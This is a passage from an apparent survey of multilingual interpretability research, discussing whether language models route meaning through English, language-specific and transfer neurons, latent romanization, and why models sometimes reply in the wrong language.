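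In the translation and cloze tasks, all three sizes of Llama 2 behaved alike. Neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. English then rose sharply, and Chinese overtook it only near the end. The translation results for the 70B model, which has 80 layers, fall into three phases:

| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Token energy | Leading language |
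|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits, where an even guess over the vocabulary would be 15 | About 20% | None |
| 41–70 | 1 to 2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

### Why "flower" need not be English

Token energy measures how much of a hidden state bears on the choice of the next token. A hidden state can contain information that points at right angles to every token's vector. Such information adds nothing to the scores, so the logit lens cannot detect it, but later layers can still use it. Wendler and colleagues define token energy E by

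E² = (mean of cos²(h, u_t) over all tokens t) / (mean of cos²(u_s, u_t) over all pairs of tokens).

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. An energy of 20% means the hidden state lines up with the token vectors about a fifth as well as they line up with each other. In layers 41 to 70, the logit lens assigns almost all the probability to an English word, yet most of the hidden state contributes little to choosing a word.

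Wendler and colleagues conclude that the middle layers hold concepts, and that these concepts are closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model saw so much English in training. In their view, the model does not translate "fleur" into "flower" and then process the English word.

A made-up example shows how a language-neutral concept can look English. Suppose a hidden state has two components, one for the concept of a flower and one for Chinese. The token "flower" has the vector (0.9, 0) and "花" has (0.6, 0.7), so the English token is more strongly tied to the concept. In a middle layer, the hidden state is (10, 0), which has a strong concept component and no language component. "Flower" scores 9 and "花" scores 6. Because probabilities depend exponentially on scores, this gap of 3 makes "flower" about 20 times as likely. A later layer adds the output language, changing the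 state to (10, 10) and the scores to 9 and 13, so "花" becomes about 55 times as likely. The logit lens would show an English word in the middle layer and a Chinese one in the later layer, even though the hidden state never contained any English.

The low token energy fits this account. If the model had fully converted "fleur" into an English word, the energy would presumably have risen in the middle layers, as it does when the model settles on the Chinese word. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a hidden state containing an English word and a lot of context would also have low energy. The concept-patching experiments by Dumas and colleagues are better evidence for neutral concepts because the researchers changed hidden states and observed the effect.

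English may also appear in the middle layers partly because it has a single token for the concept and the other language often doesn't. In the repetition task, when Llama 2 repeated Chinese words, the probability of Chinese rose together with that of English or even before it, while in the other languages English rose first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian.

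### The case for English

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) make the stronger claim that models make their main decisions about meaning in a space close to English. They studied whole sentences that models generated freely in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For example, when Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat on calm water, the logit lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". It showed no English equivalents before "du" and "le".

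Schut and colleagues then had each of four models write 720 sentences, and used the logit lens to list the English words that appeared in the hidden states. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each word of the sentence with this list and scored the best match from 1 to 5. Words that scored 4 (a close synonym) or 5 (an exact translation) counted as routing through English. They checked 100 of these judgements by hand.

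In Mandarin, 71% of words met this standard in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B. The percentage falls as the number of languages each model officially covers rises (1, 5, 8 and 23, respectively). Schut and colleagues also suggest that smaller models route more through English because they have less capacity. Size can't be the main reason, because Aya has half as many parameters as Llama and routed the least.

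Nouns and verbs often appeared in English before the model produced them in the output language, but determiners, prepositions and conjunctions rarely did in Aya and Llama. This suggests that English words appear where there is a concept to express, while the model handles grammatical words directly in the output language. If the models were translating complete English sentences, "the" and "and" should appear as well.

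The counts have weaknesses as evidence of a pivot. Schut and colleagues looked only for English equivalents, and without a similar count of, say, German words behind Dutch sentences, nobody can tell how much closer the hidden states are to English than to other languages. Words spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in English and Dutch, cannot be assigned to either, so the researchers mark them separately. The logit lens also produces words with no obvious role in the sentence. For example, when Llama wrote in Dutch about a woman who enjoys shopping with her friends, the lens decoded vulgar Dutch words from its hidden states.

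In one Dutch example, the word "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote "kweken" ("to grow"). This looks like planning in English, but "growing" may only have reflected the topic, since the prompt already contained "telen", another Dutch verb for growing crops.

Steering gives Schut and colleagues a second argument, and one that doesn't rely on the logit lens. They used the same method as Wu and colleagues' sentiment experiment, but with vectors for topics:

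h ← h + γv, with, for example, v = h(love) − h(hate)

The number γ sets the strength of the steering vector. Schut and colleagues built these vectors from sentences in each language, and added a second vector to select the output language. A trial succeeded if the model's sentence contained the target word and did not break down into repetition. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. They also worked across a wider range of layers. Schut and colleagues argue that if the space were truly universal, vectors from every language should work equally well.

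That assumes the model represents the topic equally clearly in every language. The model has seen far more English, so English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of a concept that all the languages share. Tokenization could add to the effect, because words in the dataset average 1.4 tokens in English and 2.1 in German with Llama 3.1's tokenizer, so a German concept is more likely to be spread over several positions. Topic vectors from different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so they pointed in largely the same direction. Wu and colleagues found only a small difference between English vectors and those from the language of the text. The steering results show that English has a special position, but not whether this is due to the concepts themselves or to how well the model has learned them.

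Schut and colleagues suggest their own ways to reconcile the two accounts. A model may encode a concept in more than one form and use only some of them when generating text. The tasks also differ, since a single-word translation has one right answer, while an open-ended sentence can continue in many ways.

In another experiment, the researchers took the hidden states for the same question about a country's capital in two languages and mixed them in varying proportions. The mixture's accuracy was generally between those of the two languages, which suggests that both versions of the question lead to a common representation of the fact. The models tended to answer in English, but that preference could arise entirely when they convert the fact into a word.

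### English as the default output

Anthropic's attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku show that the shared features for largeness favor the English words, so the model depends more on additional features to produce "grand" or "大". Each of these features promotes a particular word in a particular language.

The language signals also work in different ways. The French quotation-mark features promote French words. Their English counterparts have only a weak and mixed direct effect on the features for "large", and act mainly by suppressing other features that would otherwise hold back the English word and promote its equivalents in other languages. One of the suppressed features raises the scores of words for "large" in Romance languages such as French and lowers them in other languages, especially English.

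*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* interprets this as a multilingual representation with English as its default output. That position is close to Wendler and colleagues', but the graphs also locate at least part of the English advantage in the connections from concepts to words. The logit lens reads hidden states through the model's connections to its output vocabulary, so if those connections favored English, the lens would show English nouns and verbs even if the concepts themselves were language-neutral.

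This explains the word counts of Schut and colleagues better than it explains their steering results. It is also based on a single antonym question in one model.

### Three probes that disagree

The logit lens is approximate. The model's real output depends on the hidden state at layer j plus everything that later layers add to it, and the lens sets that addition to zero. If later layers always make certain adjustments, the lens will be systematically biased. Hidden states may also change format from layer to layer, so that the output step decodes early ones incorrectly.

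Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured the logit lens's bias by averaging its predictions over a large sample of text. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, an early open model, the average token probabilities from the lens differed from the model's real ones by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times as large as the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits. In more than half the layers of BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, the lens often returned the last token the model had read. These results show that the lens favors some tokens for reasons unrelated to the text, but they don't show that it exaggerates English, because Belrose and colleagues did not sort the errors by language.

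Their remedy was the tuned lens, which adjusts the hidden state before applying the output step:

TunedLens_j(h) = LogitLens(A_j h + b_j)

Each layer j has its own matrix A_j and vector b_j, which are trained to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. This removed most of the bias and gave much better predictions.

However, this training could hide an English intermediate stage. When Llama 2 translates "fleur" into Chinese, a lens trained to match the model's final outputs may learn to turn an English-looking state into a Chinese word. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this reason. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, raises the same concern more generally and cites evidence that the tuned lens skips more intermediate computation than the logit lens.

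A third approach ignores the vocabulary and looks at where hidden states lie in relation to each other. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, collected hidden states from up to 100 texts in each language and described each language's states at each layer as a cloud with a center μ and a spread Σ. They scored a new hidden state by how well it fitted each cloud:

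q(ℓ) = N(h; μ_ℓ, Σ_ℓ) / Σ_m N(h; μ_m, Σ_m)

N is the normal distribution, and the sum in the denominator runs over all candidate languages m. A state with a score of 0.9 for Turkish lies in a region that the model's hidden states occupy mostly when the model reads Turkish.

This probe is biased towards the prompt's language because it was trained on hidden states labelled by the language of the text. It also has to divide each state among the candidate languages, even if the state belongs to none of them. The clouds may also reflect script or tokenization, although the pattern was similar across school subjects.

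Bayazit and colleagues applied all three probes to the same hidden states, using exam-style questions in ten languages other than English. For the two lenses, they let the model write a short continuation from a middle layer and had a classifier identify its language. The logit lens assigned much more probability to English, while the tuned lens and the geometric probe favored the language of the question. The gap between the logit lens and the geometric probe was especially large in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1 8B, from halfway to three-quarters of the way through the layers.

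The geometric results still showed some movement towards English. In Aya 23 8B, hidden states temporarily moved towards the English cloud, and in Llama 2 7B some moved towards English and some towards other languages. In Apertus 8B, a Swiss model built for broad language coverage, almost all such movement was towards languages other than English. The geometric probe and the logit lens seldom gave the same top language in OLMo 2 and Apertus, the two models whose training Bayazit and colleagues followed, and their agreement did not improve during training.

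No independent record of a model's internal language exists, so nobody can say which probe is correct. Bayazit and colleagues treat the two probes as measuring different things. The logit lens shows which words are easy to produce from a hidden state, while the geometric probe shows which texts tend to lead to similar states. A language-neutral concept with strong ties to English words could therefore score as English on the first probe but not on the second. The comparison covers models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters and includes no interventions, so it weakens claims that rest on the logit lens alone but doesn't affect the evidence from steering experiments.

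### Models trained on less English

The English signal should change with the training data if it reflects something the model has learned. Bayazit and colleagues tested this with single-word translations between languages other than English. Llama 2 7B often kept a high probability on the English word across its layers. Aya 23 8B did this less, and Apertus less still, with the target-language word becoming more probable than the English one at an earlier layer. The results differed between models under the same probe and task, so the English signal cannot be purely an artefact of the logit lens. Instruction tuning, which often uses more English than pretraining, produced little systematic shift towards English.

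In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared three 13-billion-parameter models: Llama 2; Swallow, which is Llama 2 trained on a further 100 billion tokens, mostly Japanese; and LLM-jp, which was trained on English and Japanese in equal parts. They applied the logit lens to 166 concepts and computed the probability of a multi-token word by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Because Chinese and Japanese share many characters, they chose words that are written differently in the two languages, such as "原则" and "原則" for "principle".

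| Model | Training text | Middle layers, Japanese output | Middle layers, French output | Middle layers, Chinese output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English | English | English |
| Swallow | Llama 2 plus text that was 90% Japanese | English and Japanese | Both, with more English | Both, with more English |
| LLM-jp | Half English, half Japanese | Mostly Japanese | More English than Japanese | More Japanese than English |

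The French and Chinese results for LLM-jp are the most informative. A model with one fixed internal language should use that language whatever the output language. LLM-jp instead leaned towards whichever of its two main languages is closer to the target. This is easier to explain if the middle layers represent a concept along with some information about the output language, and the logit lens shows the best-learned word nearby. Swallow was an exception to this pattern, showing more Japanese when translating from Chinese into French than from French into Chinese. Zhong and colleagues suspect a quirk of its training data but could not verify this.

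They also tested for cultural effects with a few questions whose answers differ between countries. One, in Japanese, asked in which month the Japanese school year begins. In the middle layers, the most likely answer at first fit the culture of the internal language, and in later layers it changed to the one that fits the language of the question, here April. A few examples can't show how common this is, but they suggest that a bias towards English may affect facts as well as vocabulary.

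Harrasse and colleagues found the same kind of shared middle layers in a model trained without English, so English is not necessary for sharing. The language that appears under the logit lens seems to depend on which words the model has learned best.

### Words in Latin letters

The intermediate forms are not always English words. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2 7B to translate the French word "porte" ("door") into Hindi, where the word is pronounced "darwaza". Between layers 20 and 29, the logit lens showed pieces of the Hindi word in Latin letters, such as "aza", before the model wrote it in the Hindi script. *RomanLens* calls this latent romanization.

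The tests for this effect covered seven languages, mainly in Gemma 2 9B. A case counted as showing it if a piece of the romanized word had a probability above 0.1 in one of the last ten layers. Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian showed the effect. Chinese did not, possibly because its characters stand for words or parts of words and because the model has seen much more Chinese than the other languages.

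Many of these words take several tokens to write. In most of the languages, romanized pieces appeared in at most about 1% of cases at the first token of a word, but in up to about 20% at the last. By the last token, the model has already chosen the word and is only completing its spelling, so latent romanization looks more like a step in writing a word than a form in which the model works out what to say.

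Saji and colleagues also repeated the concept patching, taking the new concept from a word written in either its native script or Latin letters. The effects on the Italian output were nearly identical, so the model seems to reach the same concept from either spelling. In translations into Tamil and Malayalam, the target word became visible one or two layers earlier when the model had to write it in Latin letters.

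They interpret romanization as a bridge between concepts and words in other scripts. It could equally be a by-product, because they did not test whether removing the romanized forms made the output worse. In the middle of a word, their counting rule also accepts any substring of the romanized spelling, so short ones could match by chance. The finding still complicates the interpretation of the logit lens, because Latin-letter tokens in a middle layer may be romanized Hindi, and a bias towards familiar letters can be mistaken for a bias towards English.

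### What "thinks in English" can mean

The evidence is against the idea that a model literally uses English as its shared representation, turning its input into English words, processing those words and translating the result. Grammatical words are often produced without an English stage, the language the logit lens shows can change with the output language, and most of the hidden state has little to do with any word. Translating through English would also lose distinctions that English lacks. French "tu" and "vous" both become "you", and a model with only "you" to work from could not tell whether a German translation needs the familiar "du" or the polite "Sie".

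Schut and colleagues mention that models do better in other languages when a prompt tells them to translate into English first, and they take this as a sign of English-centred processing. But the result fits poorly with the literal claim that models translate everything into English internally, because such a model should gain little from translating again in writing. The gain would make sense if the internal translation were much poorer than the written one, or if the model had better-developed skills for English input.

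In a weaker sense, the phrase could mean that the model's concepts are tied more closely to English words than to words in other languages, so the model produces English unless something selects another language. This is well supported for models trained mostly on English, and it is consistent with the logit lens results, the Claude graphs and the preference for English answers. The strength of the effect varies with the training data and the probe, so a percentage of words "routed through English" means little unless the method is given.

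English might also have shaped the concepts themselves. A model could merge two ideas because English uses one word for both, even when it is working in a language that has a word for each. This would matter most for bias, since adjusting the output language would not correct it. Such an effect could explain the English advantage in steering, but so could the model having learned English better. Most of the logit lens experiments use simple words that translate cleanly, so they are poorly suited to finding such differences. Wendler and colleagues propose borrowing tests from psycholinguistics, using words that cover two concepts in one language but only one in another, or concepts that have different emotional associations in different languages.

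## Language-specific neurons and the choice of output language

A model that represents "flower" similarly in every language still has to write "fleur" in French and "花" in Chinese, so some of its parts must depend on the language. The best-studied candidates are neurons that are active mainly on text in one language. Tang and colleagues conclude that a model's proficiency in a language comes mostly from a small set of these neurons. If so, each language might have something like its own small module.

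### Language activation probability entropy

Tang and colleagues look for these neurons with language activation probability entropy, the score described in the introduction. They feed a model 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language and record each neuron's activation probability, the fraction of tokens on which its value is above zero. They then rescale each neuron's probabilities to sum to one across languages and take the entropy.

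Here is the calculation for two invented neurons and three languages:

| | Active on English | Active on French | Active on Spanish | Shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 4% | 64% | 12% | 0.05, 0.80, 0.15 | 0.61 |
| Neuron B | 60% | 75% | 65% | 0.30, 0.375, 0.325 | 1.09 |

Neuron B is active on more French tokens than neuron A, but its entropy is close to the maximum of 1.10, so the method would not classify it as a French neuron. The score measures how exclusive a neuron is to a language, which may have little to do with how much the neuron contributes to that language.

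To count as specific to a language, a neuron needs low entropy and an activation probability for that language above the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model, which was 0.515 in Llama 2 70B. Neuron A would qualify for French, where its activation probability is 0.64, but not for Spanish, where it is 0.12.

The result also depends on which languages the researchers compare. If they added Italian and neuron A was active on 60% of Italian tokens, its entropy would rise to 1.03 and it might lose its label, even though the neuron itself had not changed.

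In Llama 2 70B, the method selected about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons, or 1%. English had only 836, while each other language had roughly 5,000 to 6,200, with some neurons counted for more than one language. The second of the model's 80 layers contained about 7,000 of the selected neurons, layers 5 to 47 had only about 100 each, and the last four had more than 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early neurons help bring different languages into a common form and the late ones help turn it back into words. They support this by showing that the hidden states of a text and its translations are most alike in the middle layers, where these neurons are scarce.

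Later work has confirmed the late cluster but not always the early one. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, applied the same score to four newer models and 21 languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the selected neurons were in layers 17 to 28 of 32, with only small peaks near the start. Tang and colleagues' results for BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, also show almost no selected neurons in the early layers. The researchers don't know whether architecture or training data explains the difference.

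### What happens without them

To find out whether the model needs these neurons, Tang and colleagues set their values to zero. Perplexity rose mostly in the matching language, with some spillover between Chinese and Japanese. They also had Llama 2 70B answer open-ended questions, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. These are some of the average grades:

| Neurons set to zero | French answers | Spanish answers | Chinese answers |
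|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.19 | 3.51 | 4.30 |
| Random | 4.22 | 3.35 | 4.18 |
| French | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.69 |
| Spanish | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.51 |
| Chinese | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.46 |

Answers in each language are worst without that language's own neurons, but removing another language's neurons can also do considerable damage. French answers were almost as bad without the Spanish neurons as without the French ones. Tang and colleagues describe the effects on other languages as negligible, which fits their perplexity results better than these grades.

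In one of the damaged answers, the model kept the content but lost control of which language and script it used. The question, in simplified Chinese, asked the model to imagine standing on the summit of Mount Everest. Without its simplified Chinese neurons, the model still wrote about a climber excited to be on the summit, but it mixed traditional characters with English sentences and fragments of English words.

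### Responding, being needed and computing

"Language-specific neuron" can mean three things. For French, it can mean a neuron that is active mainly on French text, one whose removal makes the model's French worse, or one that computes something only French requires, such as a verb ending that other languages lack.

Low entropy is evidence that a neuron responds to a particular language, and ablation (switching the neuron off) can show that the model depends on it, but neither shows what the neuron computes. A neuron that slightly raises the score of every French word would pass both tests, even if all the grammar and reasoning happened elsewhere. To establish that a neuron does some French-only computation, researchers would have to trace what activates it and how later components use its output.

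For a model to have separate language modules, even more than this would have to be true, since a French module would have to do everything the model does in French. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) provide some of the most relevant evidence in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on English examples of two tasks and tested them in other languages. In one, the model decides whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other, it answers a question with words from a passage.

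During testing, Mondal and colleagues replaced the activations of the test language's neurons with typical or high values for that language. This produced no consistent gain. On the sentence task, setting these neurons in Llama to their average values changed accuracy from 75.0 to 75.2% in Hindi, from 70.0 to 70.4% in Urdu and from 80.5 to 79.5% in Vietnamese. Training only the language neurons within the feed-forward layers did not help either, and training randomly chosen neurons gave similar results.

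They also report that setting the neurons to zero raised perplexity without a matching decline on the tasks. This holds for the sentence task, where accuracy fell by at most 1.6 percentage points, but not for question answering with the entropy-selected neurons, where Llama's share of exactly correct answers fell from 56 to 33% in Chinese and from 38 to 23% in Hindi. The sentence task requires only a choice between three labels, while question answering requires the model to produce words in the language, so the neurons may matter more for writing a language than for understanding it.

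A second selection method, which replaces the zero cut-off with a high percentile of a neuron's activation values, picked largely different neurons. Zeroing these had little effect on question answering. Two methods meant to find the same language's neurons should agree better than this, so any statement about "the" French or Hindi neurons calls for caution.

### What on/off counts miss

Part of the problem may be that the entropy score depends only on whether a neuron's value is above zero. A neuron might have values around 0.2 on English and Spanish text and around 0.9 on French. Because it is active on every token in all three languages, its entropy is at the maximum, even though its values are enough to identify the French text.

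*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the count with the whole distribution of values. For each neuron, it compares languages k and m by the area that their distributions have in common:

O(k, m) = ∫ min( f_k(v), f_m(v) ) dv

Here f_k(v) describes how often the neuron takes the value v on text in language k. An overlap of 1 means the distributions are identical, and 0 means they share no values. The method then divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible. If this overlap is low enough, the neuron counts as specific to the smaller group, which may contain one or more languages.

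In Llama 3.1 8B, the method found 2,972 single-language neurons, while the entropy score found 4,587. The researchers disabled each neuron by setting it to its average value for the other languages. On Wikipedia text, this harmed performance in the matching language 4.9 times as much per neuron as disabling the entropy-selected neurons in the same way, and it barely affected the other languages. Changing random neurons by a similar amount did about 1% of the damage, so the size of the change cannot explain the result.

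The new method's largest correction is to the results for English. The entropy score assigned only 61 neurons to English, and disabling them had no measurable effect. Disabling the English neurons found by the new method did have an effect, and most of these neurons had a negative average value on English text. Llama's activation function allows values slightly below zero, down to about −0.28. A neuron with a negative value still writes to the hidden state, but on/off counts treat it as inactive. This may also be one reason Tang and colleagues counted so few English neurons, which they attributed to the dominance of English in the training data.

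Negative activations complicate ablation too. If a neuron's activation is normally −0.2 on English text, setting it to zero raises it, and zero may be a more typical value for another language. Mondal and colleagues likewise argue that setting a neuron to zero does not reliably turn it off.

The method classified 93% of the neurons it associated with Chinese as shared with other languages, most often with Japanese alone. Disabling the neurons shared only by Chinese and Japanese impaired the model's performance in both languages. A model with a separate module for each language would not have such a shared group.

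Disabling a language's own neurons reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice reading test by 4.9 percentage points in that language, averaged over seven languages, and had almost no effect on other languages. Llama normally averaged 47%, and guessing would give 25%, so it lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing. On school mathematics problems, the loss was 9.4 points. These neurons clearly matter, but if they were the core of a separate module, accuracy should have fallen much closer to chance. The result weakens the case for a separate module but does not rule one out, because a module could include many neurons that this strict selection leaves out.

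### Language or script

A neuron that responds only to Hindi text may be responding to the language or just to its Devanagari script. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* separates the two by converting sentences into Latin letters. The words and their order stay the same, so a neuron that responds to the language should respond to both versions.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the neurons selected for a language in its own script were mostly different from those selected for it in Latin letters. Their overlap, measured by intersection over union as in the paragraph test, was typically below 0.3. Removing the accent marks from the Latin version changed the set again. The romanized text did not activate English neurons either. The split persisted in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which could translate romanized text fairly well, so a failure to understand the text does not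 explain it.

Shuffling the words of each sentence had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai, the overlap between the sets of neurons identified from normal and shuffled text was often above 0.7. Since shuffling destroys most of a sentence's grammar, most of these neurons evidently respond to characters and words. They could still help process grammar, because a neuron can use word order without needing it to become active, but the high overlap makes grammar a less likely explanation for their selectivity.

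The paper concludes that models keep scripts in separate subspaces and do not form a common representation, which is more than its experiment shows. The method compares only neurons that distinguish languages, so it leaves out the language-neutral neurons where a common meaning would be found. Saji and colleagues found nearly identical effects when they patched concepts from words in native script and in Latin letters. A model can evidently use different neurons to recognise two spellings and still reach the same concept.

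The researchers also tested which neurons affect what the model writes. When they replaced the activations of neurons tied to Devanagari Hindi with their English averages, the perplexity of Llama 3.2 1B fell to less than a third of its normal value. However, the output had switched to fluent English, so the lower perplexity did not reflect better Hindi. Making the same replacement in neurons that responded to Hindi in both scripts changed perplexity by only 5%.

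In a separate test, zeroing the Hindi neurons that still responded when words were shuffled nearly tripled perplexity, while zeroing those that responded only to normal word order raised it by 8%. The paper presents all these results as evidence that neurons unaffected by surface changes matter most for generation. The shuffling results support that, but the script results suggest the opposite, because the script-bound neurons had the larger effect. Script-bound neurons seem to be important for determining the form of the output.

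### Steering the output language

If these neurons help to fix the output language, raising their activity should change it, as swapping language features did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurgurov and colleagues tested this with six simple questions, such as "How are you today?", in 21 languages. They set the neurons of the question's language to zero and added each target-language neuron's average activation to its current value:

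a_i ← a_i + b_i

Llama 3.1 8B answered in the target language 42% of the time with 1% of neurons selected, and 55% with 5% selected. Without switching off the neurons for the question's language, these rates fell to 31% and 43%. Replacing activations worked less well than adding to them. The method could make the model answer a German question in Japanese, but languages that were probably rarer in its training were harder to force. A language-identification program produced the scores, so they do not measure the quality of the answers.

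Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, report an average success rate of about 90% in small models, but by a more lenient measure. They gave a model an incomplete factual sentence and compared the probabilities of the right answer in the sentence's language and in the target language. A trial succeeded if the intervention raised the probability of the target-language answer relative to the other, even if the original-language answer remained more likely. Steering from Indonesian to the closely related Malay with the same setting succeeded in only 48 to 57% of trials in two of the three models.

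Findings differ on whether amplification also improves a model's performance in a language. Gurgurov and colleagues found modest gains, up to 10 to 20% for some language pairs, and attribute the contrast with Mondal and colleagues' results partly to their own gentler method. Rahmanisa and colleagues found gains of up to 10% in some cases, but across three knowledge and reasoning tests in six models, amplifying a language's own neurons changed average accuracy by only −0.8 to +1.3 percentage points. Amplifying another language's neurons usually lowered accuracy, by as much as 7 points on average.

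The effect on output language is much larger and more consistent than the effect on accuracy, as would be expected if the neurons mostly select and produce a language while other parts of the model do most of the reasoning. However, amplification is a crude test of skill, because raising a neuron's activation beyond its usual range can disrupt its other functions.

With the distribution-aware method, changing the English neurons with positive average values switched a model from another language into English 96% of the time. Changing those same neurons switched it from English into another language only 15% of the time, whereas changing the English neurons with negative averages did so 75% of the time. The interventions in both directions also adjusted the other language's neurons. Writing English and switching out of it may therefore depend on partly different neurons.

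### Transfer neurons

The early and late neurons may have a more specific role. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) propose that some neurons move hidden states from the region typical of one language into a shared region, and others move them back out. A neuron adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by its activation α, to the hidden state, so each active neuron shifts the state slightly in one direction.

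Tezuka and Inoue measure whether the push goes towards a chosen center C. If h is the hidden state just before the feed-forward network acts, the neuron's score is the average over many sentences of

cos( h + αv, C ) − cos( h, C ).

A positive score means that the neuron, acting alone, brings the state closer to the target, C. In layers 1 to 20, C was the average of the states for English sentences and their translations, taken as the center of the shared region. In layers 21 to 32, it was the average state for the output language. The researchers selected the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons of each kind, about 0.2% of all neurons in Llama 3 8B, for Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian.

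The neurons that move states into the shared region were mostly not language-specific. Dutch and Italian shared a large majority of them, though Japanese shared fewer with either. The neurons that move states back out responded more selectively to their own language, especially the 100 strongest. This selectivity fits the late-layer language features that Harrasse and colleagues found. The overlap among the inward neurons might also help explain why newer models have few language-specific neurons in their early layers, since a model could use the same neurons to bring many languages into the shared region but needs a separate destination for each language on the way out.

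Switching off the inward neurons made the hidden states of translations hardly more similar than those of unrelated sentences, an effect that random neurons did not have. It also reduced the model's ability to answer questions. Among questions that the model had originally answered fairly well, the average score out of 1 changed as follows:

| Language | Original score | Change without inward neurons | Change without random neurons |
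|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |

Tezuka and Inoue conclude that the model reasons badly when its input fails to reach the shared region. This doesn't easily explain why the damage was greatest for Italian and Dutch. By the researchers' own measurements, these two languages start close to English and should need to move the least, while Japanese and Korean start far away. Some of these neurons may do general work that Italian and Dutch depend on more heavily, and may change the position of hidden states only as a side effect.

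The experiment's design also makes the center of the shared region partly English, so the experiment cannot show whether the region is English. The better-supported part of the hypothesis is that the step out of the shared region is more language-specific than the step into it.

### From an English default to the target language

Transfer neurons show how a hidden state might move towards a language, but not when the model commits to one. The layer-by-layer patching of Qian and Scherrer, in which copied hidden states switched Gemma's output to English before they carried any content, gives a rough timetable:

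| Layer at which copying takes effect | Gemma 3 4B (34 layers) | Qwen3.5 9B (32 layers) | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output switches to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content carries over | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Output switches to a specific other language | 24 | 28 | 24 |

An average state from many translations into English caused the switch about as well as a state copied from a single translation. Adding the difference between the average states for the two translation directions also worked about as well. At this stage, the push towards English behaves like a single direction in the model's activation space, shared by all sentences. In Llama, the change built up over several layers, so its first two stages are harder to separate.

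Qian and Scherrer interpret this as a default that the model sets before it settles on the requested language. Logit lens results support this interpretation. When Gemma translated from English into Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian, Latin letters became dominant between layers 16 and 19. English function words such as "the" peaked at 47% of the probability at layer 22 and had almost disappeared by the end. In translations into Russian, Cyrillic stayed at 10% or less until layer 23 and reached 97% in the last layer.

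The default seems to include English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script, since switches into those languages took effect at about the same depth as switches into English. The logit lens can exaggerate the role of English, as the previous section explained, but patching, which doesn't rely on the logit lens, gives a similar order here.

The late stage is harder to identify. Copying one hidden state changed the output from Khmer to Chinese in up to 44% of cases, but from Nynorsk to Swedish in only 12% and from Ukrainian to Russian in only 8%. Because the model can recover the requested language from the rest of the prompt, the timings show when the last token's state can change the output language. The model may first represent its choice at a different point.

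### Replies in the wrong language

Users sometimes ask a question in one language and get an answer in another, usually English. This could happen if a model's middle layers default to English and the later signal that has to override this default is too weak. The model may then work out a suitable answer but write it in English.

Tang and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B answered Indonesian questions in Indonesian only 40% of the time. They suspected that the model's Indonesian neurons had not become active, so they raised them to their average activation on Indonesian text. The model then answered in Indonesian 99% of the time. The same intervention for Vietnamese raised the figure from 60% to 97%. GPT-4's grades for the answers changed little, from 4.16 to 4.28 in Indonesian and from 3.70 to 3.57 in Vietnamese. The model could evidently write in both languages but often failed to select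 them.

The success of this remedy does not prove that low activity in these neurons caused the errors. A strong push towards Indonesian could correct the output language whatever the cause, and Tang and colleagues do not report whether the neurons were less active in the wrong-language replies. Qian and Scherrer also link such replies to a failure of language control, but they cite earlier research for this and did not test it.

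Gurgurov and colleagues' experiments suggest that several languages compete for the output. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a set of 70 questions in English and switched off the neurons for one major language after another. With the English neurons off, the model sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian. With the French neurons also off, the replies that changed language were mostly in Russian, and as the researchers switched off the neurons for more languages, replies in Arabic, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese appeared. Some answers stayed in English throughout, so the model's preference for English does not come only from the selected neurons.

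A wrong-language reply can be in a language other than English. When Qian and Scherrer asked Gemma to translate from English into Kashmiri, a language-identification program labelled 92% of the outputs as Hindi. Some of these may have been Kashmiri that the program misidentified, since the test used the Devanagari script for both languages. But if most of the labels are right, Gemma usually didn't default to English, and instead produced the correct script in the better-known language that uses it.

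## Whether grammar is computed by the same parts in every language

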